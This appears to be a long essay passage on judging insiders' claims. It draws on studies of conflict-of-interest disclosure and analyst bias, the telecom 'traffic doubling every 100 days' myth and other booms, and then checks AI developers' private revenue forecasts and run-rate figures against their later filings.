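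Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some expected listeners to take their advice less seriously and inflated it to compensate, though a smaller group became more restrained for fear of seeming absurd. Advisers also feel freer to exaggerate after disclosure, as participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had been warned. So when a podcast guest mentions that he owns shares in an AI company, the disclosure is no reason for listeners to be less wary.

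Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two dice gambles, and some would gain only if the other person picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse gamble, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had told them. Those who had been told trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. People resisted better when they learned of the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think. An investor who hears a founder's pitch should probably wait until after the meeting to commit any money.

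A suggested number can influence people even when they know its source wants to mislead them. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50% too high or too low, along with similar figures on other topics. Some students read a warning that the figures came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The figures strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference. Investors can partly protect themselves by writing down their own estimate before an executive names a figure.

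Other researchers are less pessimistic. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners learned to handle disclosure after many rounds of feedback, and another in which it worked better when listeners could punish biased advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has defended the pessimistic view since his dissertation, but his objection matters for AI because many executives sincerely believe their forecasts. Investors also have to wait years to check a forecast of 2030 revenue,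 whereas the coins in a jar can be counted the same day.

A second opinion from a neutral adviser helps only under narrow conditions. In the 2011 experiments, listeners gave conflicted advice less weight only when they received both opinions together, knew which adviser was conflicted, and could see that the conflicted advice was extreme. Reading an independent analyst's report a month after a founder's presentation may therefore do little to correct the impression the founder made.

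### How investors read analysts

Students playing for a few dollars might be more careless than people investing their savings. Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar tested this by studying how investors responded to share recommendations from brokerage analysts. These analysts benefit from optimism because a buy recommendation can generate trades from anyone, while a sell recommendation mostly concerns people who already own the shares. The incentive is stronger for "affiliated" analysts, whose banks also help the company they are rating to sell its shares or bonds.

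Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that under 5% of recommendations between late 1993 and 2002 were "sell" or "strong sell". They used trade size to separate institutions from individuals. Large traders acted as if every rating were one step too high, buying after a "strong buy", doing nothing unusual after a "buy" and selling after a "hold". Small traders bought after both "buy" and "strong buy" and did nothing unusual after a "hold". Large traders also gave less weight to positive recommendations from affiliated analysts, while small traders treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), also reports that large traders adjust their response downwards.

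Over one year, a portfolio that took affiliated analysts' recommendations literally lagged the market by 17.8%, compared with 4.5% for one that did the same with unaffiliated analysts' recommendations. Much of that gap seems to come from the kinds of company the two groups covered. Among companies that had recently sold shares, the affiliated analysts' picks returned 11.5%, the unaffiliated analysts' picks 13.8%, and a portfolio of all such companies 15.8%.

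Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that does not explain why they took a "hold" at face value. They also showed no unusual response to analysts at firms that never sold shares for companies, even though these analysts' independence was easy to check and their recommendations were the least biased.

Private meetings have given analysts a newer reason to flatter managers. Bradley and colleagues found that analysts who organised a company's investor tours were much more positive about its shares than other analysts were. This difference was typically at least three times the one associated with investment-banking ties. The same analysts set unusually low short-term earnings forecasts, which the company could then beat. Analysts who were sincerely optimistic would have set high forecasts too, so the combination suggests these analysts were trying to please managers.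 An analyst who arranges meetings with an AI company's executives is not an independent check on what those executives say.

Large traders succeeded because they compared each rating with the ones analysts usually give. The same approach suits earnings calls, where nearly every remark about AI is positive.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also give too little weight to advisers who have no reason to mislead them. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when they had no sign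 of the adviser's quality, and 48% when the adviser seemed good.

The same error appears in the coin-jar experiment. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48 on average, already below the true $18.16, and their listeners' average guess was even lower, at $14.21. Listeners' average error was no smaller when the advice was honest than when it was inflated and they did not know the adviser's motive.

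Moving only 37% of the way toward the adviser's estimate reduces accuracy only slightly if the adviser knows no more than the listener. Suppose each typically misses by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Moving halfway would cut the listener's typical miss to 7.1 points, and moving 37% of the way would cut it to 7.3. Moving too little matters much more if the adviser typically misses by only 5 points. The listener should then move 80% of the way, for a typical miss of 4.5 points, and moving only 48% leaves a typical miss of 5.7. Resisting advice therefore hurts accuracy most when the adviser knows far more than the listener, as insiders often do.

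People underuse advice even when they get feedback. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* learned the right answer after each trial, but still missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from advice. They favoured their own judgement even when they did not overrate their ability. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends this caution on the grounds that people learn it in a world where trusting the wrong person can be disastrous. That defence applies to an investor facing a persuasive founder, but it gives her no reason to resist an adviser with nothing to sell.

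### A private assurance about margins

Someone who fails to correct for an adviser's bias, but also gives all advice too little weight, may reach a sensible estimate by accident. Suppose an investor puts a private AI developer's gross margin at 40%, and its chief executive tells her over dinner that it is 60%. She has reason to think that such executives overstate margins by about 10 points. With that correction, the chief executive's figures are typically twice as accurate as her own. She should correct 60% to 50%, then move 80% of the way there, to 48%. If she forgets the correction but moves only the usual 37% of the way towards 60%, she ends up at almost the same figure, 47%.

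If the chief executive instead admits to a margin of 30%, the listener should still correct the figure, to 20%, because Rogers and Stocken found that managers' bad-news forecasts were about as optimistic as their good-news ones. The listener should then lower her estimate to 24%, but her usual habit would leave it at about 36%. Her two mistakes cancelled out for good news, but here they both keep her estimate too high.

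A listener needs a different rule for someone with no stake in the company, such as a customer's engineer who has measured how much work the developer's system saves. The engineer has no sales motive to correct for, so the main danger is that the listener will barely change her mind. This applies equally to a sceptic who hears that the system works and an enthusiast who hears that it does not.

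## Insider claims in earlier technology booms

The studies of earnings calls and private meetings cover thousands of ordinary claims, but a boom can rest on one extraordinary claim that a whole industry believes and builds on. The claims behind earlier booms are now old enough to check. In the late 1990s, people across the telecommunications industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory and then at the University of Minnesota, estimated the true rate at the time and later traced how the false one had spread.

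### Doubling every 100 days

UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that connect local ones. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites a trade association that traced the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. That year Michael O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, gave the 100-day figure in a white paper from the software company Inktomi. He added that "demand will far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future", as Dreazen later reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. AI executives now make a similar claim about demand for computing power.

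The figure had been right shortly before. Traffic on the American backbone roughly doubled each year from 1990 to 1994, when the National Science Foundation funded and measured the network. Then, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999), it grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days. Dreazen attributes the surge to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which brought in the general public. Growth fell back to about 100% a year in 1997 and stayed near that rate for the next five years.

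A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in one year, 158-fold in two and nearly 2,000-fold in three, while one that doubles every year grows only eightfold in three years. The table applies the 100-day rate to the middle of Odlyzko's estimate for December 1997 and compares the result with the estimates in his slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002).

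| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 510,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6.4 million |

Carriers did not publish their traffic, so the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months looked unverifiable. Odlyzko tested it in *Internet growth*. Doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have increased traffic almost 17-million-fold. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, that would have been about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

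WorldCom's own statements also conflicted. In an early 1998 interview, John Sidgmore, who ran its internet business, said that internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold each year. Both could be true if UUNET's prices were falling by about 80% a year, but Coffman and Odlyzko noted that those prices had not recently fallen.

### One witness, many voices

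*The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated early on that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days" and attributed the estimate to UUNET six pages later. The Associated Press attributed the figure to the government in its newspaper coverage. Inktomi's data ended in 1996, so the evidence was more than a year old when the Commerce Department published it. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in reports from the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. Someone who had heard it from a company, both agencies and a newspaper was therefore still relying on one source.

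By 2000 people were using the claim that internet traffic doubled about every hundred days to sell shares and plan networks. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that it proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand in the next few years. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, repeated a version of it in a book. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that traffic there was doubling at about that rate, but Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth myths* that figures from the exchange's own website put the doubling time at 180 days or more.

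Some of the error came from careless listening. Odlyzko (2010), writing to a mailing list of network engineers, explained that O'Dell and Sidgmore had mostly been describing the capacity of UUNET's own network rather than traffic on the whole internet. In 1998 Sidgmore had said that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. UUNET's slides show its domestic network growing about sevenfold a year between mid-1997 and mid-1999, or doubling every 130 days. The insiders were roughly right about their own network, but the press and public thought they were describing all internet use. Odlyzko also found a public question-and-answer session in which Sidgmore and another industry insider talked past each other, one about traffic and the other about capacity.

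Vint Cerf, a WorldCom executive and one of the internet's designers, told Dreazen that the figure honestly described the orders the company was seeing. That defence, which concerns orders, doesn't cover UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, who said in September 2000 that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" for five years. Within months O'Dell himself was estimating that traffic doubled once a year, according to an email that Odlyzko cites in the exchange reproduced by Coluccio (2010). A listener who hears that demand for AI is growing tenfold could avoid the same mistake by asking whether the speaker measured orders, capacity or use, and whether the figure covers one company or the whole market.

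### The engineers who kept quiet

Rivals do not always expose a false claim, even when they can see part of the truth and would gain by exposing it. In 2010 Odlyzko asked the engineers on the mailing list what they had believed, and summarised the replies in *off-topic*. Those who joined the industry late, or worked at small firms whose own traffic was growing very fast, tended to take the 100-day figure seriously. Veterans at large networks, who could watch the traffic passing between networks and talk to equipment suppliers, had decided by the late 1990s that it was false, but they did not say so in public.

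Their reasons were ordinary. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that reporting slower growth would make people think the company was losing customers. Other engineers did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim that the internet was growing tenfold a year also helped people win budgets, since nobody examined expansion plans closely while people believed it. Staff at AT&T's internet service had been repeating the claim to customers. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko showed them that the true figure was twofold. Many seemed disappointed, which surprised him, because AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant the company was gaining ground.

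Speaking had a downside for these engineers, as it does for the managers in Verrecchia's model, so outsiders could infer little from their silence. The replies are recollections from a decade later, and some people may remember being more sceptical than they were. Outsiders could still have found the correct figure, because AT&T's two researchers had published their estimate in 1998.

### How much fibre the claim explains

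Odlyzko estimates that American carriers increased their long-distance fibre mileage fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. New equipment meanwhile let each fibre carry about a hundred times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

That fourfold figure can be reproduced from traffic at the end of 1997. Voice calls took 45% of long-distance bandwidth and were growing 10% a year, private corporate lines took 45% and were growing 40%, and the internet took 10% and was doubling every year. At those rates, after four years they would need 0.66, 1.73 and 1.6 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network, or about 4 times in total. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it alone would have needed nearly 2,500 times the bandwidth of the 1997 network. A carrier that believed that claim would have thought even a 500-fold expansion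 too small.

The bust was severe. Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use, that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of two years, and that most long-haul carriers had filed for bankruptcy protection. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere.

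The traffic claim was not the only cause of the glut. Fibre mileage grew only slightly faster than demand, and most of the excess capacity came from equipment that multiplied what each fibre could carry. Digging costs far more than glass, so it made sense for carriers to lay spare strands in each trench, which makes the 2.7% figure look worse than it was. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that carriers' physical building was not excessive, but that their swaps and leases of one another's lines were. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the episode to changes in technology and regulation. The false traffic figure probably mattered most because it made investors willing to fund a dozen similar networks at once.

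### Sheep, dotcoms and blockchains

Promoters had overestimated demand long before. In the 1840s British railway companies hired "traffic takers" to estimate how much business a proposed line would attract. Odlyzko's slides quote a story about one who surveyed a route in 1844. He counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, doubled or trebled the total for "development", and calculated that sheep alone would earn the line 15%. If the fair was annual, his estimate was at least 730 times the number of sheep he counted. The story comes from someone mocking the trade, so it is better evidence of how traffic takers inflated estimates than of how often they did.

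Odlyzko calculates that spending on British railways in the 1840s was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in today's American economy, and that individuals supplied almost all of it. Promoters told investors that the new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile, but actual costs were usually 50% to 100% higher. A line forecast to earn 10% on £20,000 a mile would earn 5% if it cost twice as much, even if traffic matched the forecast. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* treats investors' faith in these figures as mass delusion. Other economic historians disagree and find that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the period.

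During the dotcom boom, a company could claim very little and still see its shares rise. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that changed to an internet-style name in 1998 and 1999. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online. It was far larger than the gain Boyuan Li found for extra AI talk on earnings calls, though the dotcom companies were mostly tiny and the two measures differ.

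Stephanie Cheng and colleagues found the same eagerness for blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, in *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019). Investors bid up companies when their official filings first mentioned vague blockchain plans, and the gains then largely reversed. In the best-known case, the drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017, and its share price nearly tripled in a day. Nasdaq delisted the company the next year.

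### Driverless cars, late and elsewhere

In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals carrying paying passengers by 2021. General Motors planned a driverless taxi service in large cities for 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. All three companies missed these deadlines. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

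Marcus cites driverless cars as a reason to doubt what insiders say about AGI. The record supports him on dates, but it does not support the conclusion that the cars would never work. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, before Ford's deadline, and now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities. That is still a tiny share of car trips. An investor who believed Ford in 2016 was nearly right about when driverless taxis would first appear, but wrong about how quickly they would spread and which company would run them.

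### The forecast that chip makers kept

The Commerce Department report that repeated the 100-day figure also stated that computing power had doubled every 18 months for thirty years. That idea also came from an insider. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, taking chips from about 60 components to 65,000.

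Moore's forecast seemed no better than UUNET's. He worked for a company that sold chips, and he was extrapolating from a handful of data points. By his own later count, the number of components per chip doubled nine times in the decade instead of ten, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two, after growth of about 500-fold. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. Transistor counts rose from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, to 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 51 years.

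From the start, anyone could check Moore's claim by counting the components on the newest chips. In his article, Moore also argued that likely obstacles, such as heat and the share of chips that come out faulty, would not stop progress within the decade. When the trend slowed, he revised his figure, whereas Boyne was still quoting the growth of 1995 and 1996 five years later.

The forecast may also have helped cause its own success. To shrink its circuits, a chip maker needs finer printing machines, purer materials and new design software at about the same time. Suppliers lose money if they deliver these years before chip makers are ready. An agreed pace solves that problem, and in the 1990s the American industry's trade association began to publish a roadmap of what each generation of chips would require and when. Firms had reason to keep to it because their suppliers and competitors were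 working to the same dates. Moore came to regard the prediction as largely self-fulfilling.

Belief alone was not enough, though. Smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, so each generation brought in money for the next. Planning failed when it ran into physical limits. Around 2000, Intel's engineers expected to reach clock speeds of 10 gigahertz, but a few years later heat stopped them a little below 4, and the whole industry had to change its designs.

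Insiders in the telecommunications boom predicted growth in traffic, which they did not control. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street analyst who promoted Level 3's shares, argued that in this business "capacity actually creates demand". If so, carriers could have made the traffic forecast come true by laying more cable. Odlyzko had data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, whose link to America grew in capacity by 165% a year between 1996 and 2001, while traffic on it grew 88% a year. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual pace. Shortages can hold traffic down, and some engineers thought they had done so in 1997, but extra capacity did not make people use the network at the promised rate.

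Chip makers chose how many transistors to put on a chip, but carriers had no such control over how much people downloaded. Hutton, Lee and Shu found that managers' earnings forecasts show the same division between what insiders control and what they don't, and it also applies to AI testimony. Companies that believe in larger models can pay to build them, so their forecasts of model size are partly plans. Their forecasts of what customers will pay for those models are closer to the carriers' claim about traffic.

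### What famous cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often insiders are wrong, because people remember them for how they ended. Suppose insiders make 100 bold claims and 60 turn out true. If historians write about 30 of the 40 false claims and only 6 of the true ones, 83% of the claims in their books will be false, compared with 40% of all the claims made. Memoirs by successful founders are slanted the other way, toward claims that came true. The study of dotcom names is less prone to this bias because Cooper and colleagues selected companies by what they announced, not by what became of them.

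Retelling also distorts the cases. A promoter in 1720 supposedly sold shares in "an undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is". Odlyzko (2020) concludes that the tale is apocryphal and combines, with embellishment, several real offers and a hoax. The hoax was a newspaper advertisement, and the people who placed it later offered refunds and explained that they had wanted to show how credulous the public was. Odlyzko still thinks the legend only slightly exaggerates what investors did.

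Stories about bubbles also leave out the sceptics who were wrong. At the end of 1994, someone who knew that backbone traffic had doubled every year since 1990 would have expected it to quadruple by the end of 1996, but it grew more than ninetyfold. One of Odlyzko's correspondents recalled engineers who, before the surge, routinely doubled their marketing department's forecasts, though Odlyzko had not confirmed this. Someone who cut every growth claim to the long-run trend would have forecast badly in 1995 and 1996 but well from 1997.

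A claim can also be right about the direction of growth but wrong about the timing. Traffic that doubles every year takes eleven years to grow 2,000-fold, compared with about three years at the claimed rate of one doubling every 100 days. The eight-year delay matters a great deal to a company that borrowed to build, because an unpaid debt at 10% interest more than doubles in that time. The fibre may also be obsolete by then. Odlyzko's impression is that carriers never used much of the fibre they laid around 2000, because better fibre came along, although some pulled the new strands through the old conduits.

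Even an accurate forecast may not protect an investor. According to Odlyzko, Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, correctly expected demand to double about once a year. It still went bankrupt, partly because competitors who believed demand would grow faster laid cables of their own. Customers got very cheap bandwidth as a result.

Odlyzko writes in *The Railway Mania of the 1860s* that Britain's railway lines of the 1840s were a disaster for investors but left the country with an extremely useful national network. The smaller mania of the 1830s also had a price collapse, but it went on to pay investors more than the market did. Promoters in both decades were right that railways would change the country.

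## AI companies' private financial claims compared with later accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add its results for July to September. Outsiders could then check claims that the company had made in private. Its investors had waited less than two years to learn whether those claims were right.

Figures in a prospectus deserve more trust than those on a leaked slide because a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus. However, the figures still come from the company. Rijo notes that the 2026 interim statements are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

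### Forecasts that proved too low

In February 2025 Anthropic reportedly showed investors a base case (its central scenario) with revenue of $2.2 billion for 2025 and $12 billion for 2027. That October it was reportedly targeting run-rate revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the current quarter, which was two-thirds over. The table compares these forecasts with the run rates that Anthropic later announced and the revenue in its filings, as collected in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

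| Forecast | Later result | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion | $4.585 billion | 2.1 |
| 2027 revenue of $12 billion | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | 1.4, a year early |
| 2026 run rate of $20–26 billion | $47 billion in May 2026 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| Second-quarter 2026 revenue of $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion | 1.06 |

An investor who halved the 2025 forecast to allow for salesmanship would have expected $1.1 billion, less than a quarter of the actual revenue. Anthropic was much more accurate in June, when it knew two months of sales and had one left to predict.

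This is the reverse of the pattern in Japan, where companies that needed financing published forecasts above their confidential ones. Anthropic may have deliberately set targets that it could beat, or it may not have expected the demand. Its computing bills suggest the second. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. If managers had privately expected such sales, they would have had good reason to reserve cheaper capacity earlier. But they may have found none to reserve, or may have feared signing long contracts for demand that might not last.

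Four forecasts from one company aren't enough evidence that AI developers generally forecast too low. Anthropic is in the table because it grew fast enough to go public. A developer whose forecasts were ten times too high would probably never have published a prospectus to check them against.

### What a run rate measures

Most of Anthropic's public claims about revenue before October were run rates. At the end of May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed several from the company's announcements: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion by 6 April, and $47 billion in May. Two days later Willison (2026) quoted the formula behind them, which Reuters Breakingviews had obtained from an unnamed source. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times one month's subscription fees. For example, $1.8 billion of usage and $550 million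 of subscriptions would give $23.4 billion plus $6.6 billion, or $30 billion. The prospectus confirmed the formula five months later.

Anthropic reported $4.731 billion of revenue for the first quarter, well below the roughly $7.5 billion that is a quarter of April's $30 billion annualized figure. The two figures are consistent because sales were growing so fast that they were far higher in the last four weeks of the quarter than in the first four.

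Anthropic's run rates imply revenue of about $4.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, within 4% of what it reported. This estimate treats all revenue as usage, for simplicity, and assumes that sales grew at a steady percentage rate. A $9 billion run rate means about $0.7 billion of sales in the last 28 days of December, and a $30 billion run rate means about $2.3 billion in the 28 days to 6 April. Sales would therefore have risen by about 42% every 28 days, bringing in about $1.0 billion, $1.4 billion and $2.0 billion in the first three 28-day periods of 2026, and another $0.5 billion in the last six days of March.

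May's $47 billion run rate is $11.75 billion a quarter, and second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion. The two nearly match because May is the middle month of that quarter, so its sales were close to the quarter's average. April's run rate overstated first-quarter revenue by more than half and understated second-quarter revenue by about a third. For a company growing this quickly, a run rate overstates recent revenue and, if the growth continues, understates revenue in the near future.

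Journalists often drop the distinction between run rate and annual revenue. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described the company as on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue, citing its latest funding round, but the figure stated there was a $47 billion run rate. The description may well turn out right, since revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion and a fourth quarter no better than the third would bring the year to about $50 billion. But that is because sales kept growing after May, which no one could have known from the run rate.

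The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* advised readers to treat a later figure, a $65 billion run rate for July, cautiously because it came from one unnamed source, reflected the company's best recent month and appeared ahead of a share sale. The advice was sound given what readers could know, but the figure also proved sound, since third-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to $67.8 billion.

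Anthropic's latest official revenue run rate is $81 billion, for 31 October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates that it rose 14% from about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic cautions that the number is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, that holidays can affect it, and that it can include sales to customers whom the company later finds breaking its rules.

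### OpenAI's missed targets

OpenAI's claims are harder to check because its figures have mostly come out through leaks. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors gives the main figures as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

The accounts confirm Gerstner's $13 billion, but if Altman meant a run rate when he called that figure too low, they don't prove him wrong. Anthropic finished 2025 with a run rate about twice its revenue for the year, so the chief executive of a growing company can truthfully quote a number far above the revenue in that year's accounts. To check such a claim later, listeners need to know whether it referred to run rate or annual revenue.

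In the spring of 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for weekly users and monthly sales. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar told Bloomberg that the company was meeting its objectives and seeing a "vertical wall of demand", according to Fortune. Her reply doesn't necessarily contradict the reports, because a company can have more demand than it can serve and still miss an ambitious target, and her "objectives" may not be the targets in the reports. Outsiders could not check either account without seeing the targets.

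Later results favour Friar's account, at least in direction. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users by August, and The Information later reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, three times the quarterly average for 2025. The reports could still be right, since OpenAI could have reached both levels later than planned.

The two companies' records are also connected. Axios cites data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. Sacra describes companies that use both developers' models and move work between them as new versions come out. So some of Anthropic's unexpected revenue was probably revenue OpenAI had expected. Executives at either company know their own product plans, but their sales forecasts also depend on when a rival will release something better, which they can't see.

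Whether a company misses its forecast also depends on how ambitious the forecast was. Anthropic's ratios of actual to forecast results look very good partly because its forecasts were modest. A company with the same results but higher forecasts would look worse.

### The whole sale or only a share

Comparing $17 billion at Anthropic with $10 billion at OpenAI is also misleading because the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Customers can buy either developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. The developer can book the sale gross, counting everything the customer paid as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, or net, counting only what it receives. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys $1 of usage through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the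 whole dollar and OpenAI counts about 20 cents. Futurum considers both treatments defensible. Under accounting rules, the treatment broadly depends on whether the developer controls the service until the customer gets it or only supplies another company that sells it.

Profit is the same either way. Suppose the cloud company keeps 25 cents of the dollar and the computing costs 30 cents:

| | Gross | Net |
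|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $0.25 | – |
| Computing cost | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Profit | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 45% | 60% |

Booking revenue gross makes a company look bigger and less profitable per dollar of revenue. An investor who values both companies at, say, 20 times revenue would pay a third more for the one that books gross, even though their profits are identical.

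OpenAI reportedly claimed in the spring of 2026 that booking cloud companies' sales gross, including the share those companies kept, overstated Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. Anthropic's prospectus settles part of the dispute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that the company does book these sales gross, and Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that nearly half of its first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If half of the $30 billion came that way, an $8 billion overstatement would require the cloud companies to keep about 53% of the price. The difference would be under $4 billion if they kept 25%, and $12 billion if they kept 80%, as in Futurum's example for OpenAI. The $8 billion figure is possible, but it depends on a fee that OpenAI had no obvious way to observe,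 and OpenAI was a competitor with its own shares to sell.

By the same calculation for the third quarter, even if cloud companies kept 80% of the revenue from half of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic's net revenue would be about $10.2 billion, roughly level with OpenAI's. At any lower fee, Anthropic would lead, though by less than in the headline figures.

### Sales that the seller helps to pay for

Accurate revenue figures can also give a false idea of demand. A seller may provide some of the money its customers spend (supplier financing) or charge less than the service costs to provide (subsidy). Robert Pozen, a former Fidelity executive who teaches at MIT, has warned about both practices.

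If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion more revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. People call such arrangements circular because the money returns to where it started. They aren't necessarily improper, and the cloud company gets a stake in the developer. But that stake is valuable only if the developer eventually finds its own customers, and the $10 billion in revenue is poor evidence that it will.

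Ehsan makes this point about Amazon and Alphabet, which both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Some of what they invest comes back as cloud spending, so outsiders can't tell how much of their cloud growth would exist without the investment. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, to $45.98 billion, but Amazon does not disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. Its second-quarter profit also included a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain, mostly on its Anthropic stake. An Amazon executive who praises demand for Claude speaks as a supplier, reseller and shareholder, so the praise adds little to what Anthropic's own executives have said.

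OpenAI's 2025 revenue covered 38% of its costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Microsoft therefore received more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so some of that money must have come from investors or lenders.

Anthropic was in a much stronger position in 2026. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash over the first nine months. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised about $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. It has therefore kept most of its suppliers' investments so far. Whether that lasts depends on sales, because Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone, according to Rijo.

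The accounts also help show whether Anthropic subsidizes its customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on computing infrastructure, including the computing used for research. It was below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, meaning Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned from customers. It rose to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and slipped to 1.72 in the third. In both of those quarters, customers on average paid enough to cover the computing used to serve them and the computing used for research. Some customers may still be subsidized, because about a fifth of revenue comes from subscriptions, and serving someone who uses a flat-fee plan all day may cost far more than the fee.

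### The third quarter and the promise for 2028

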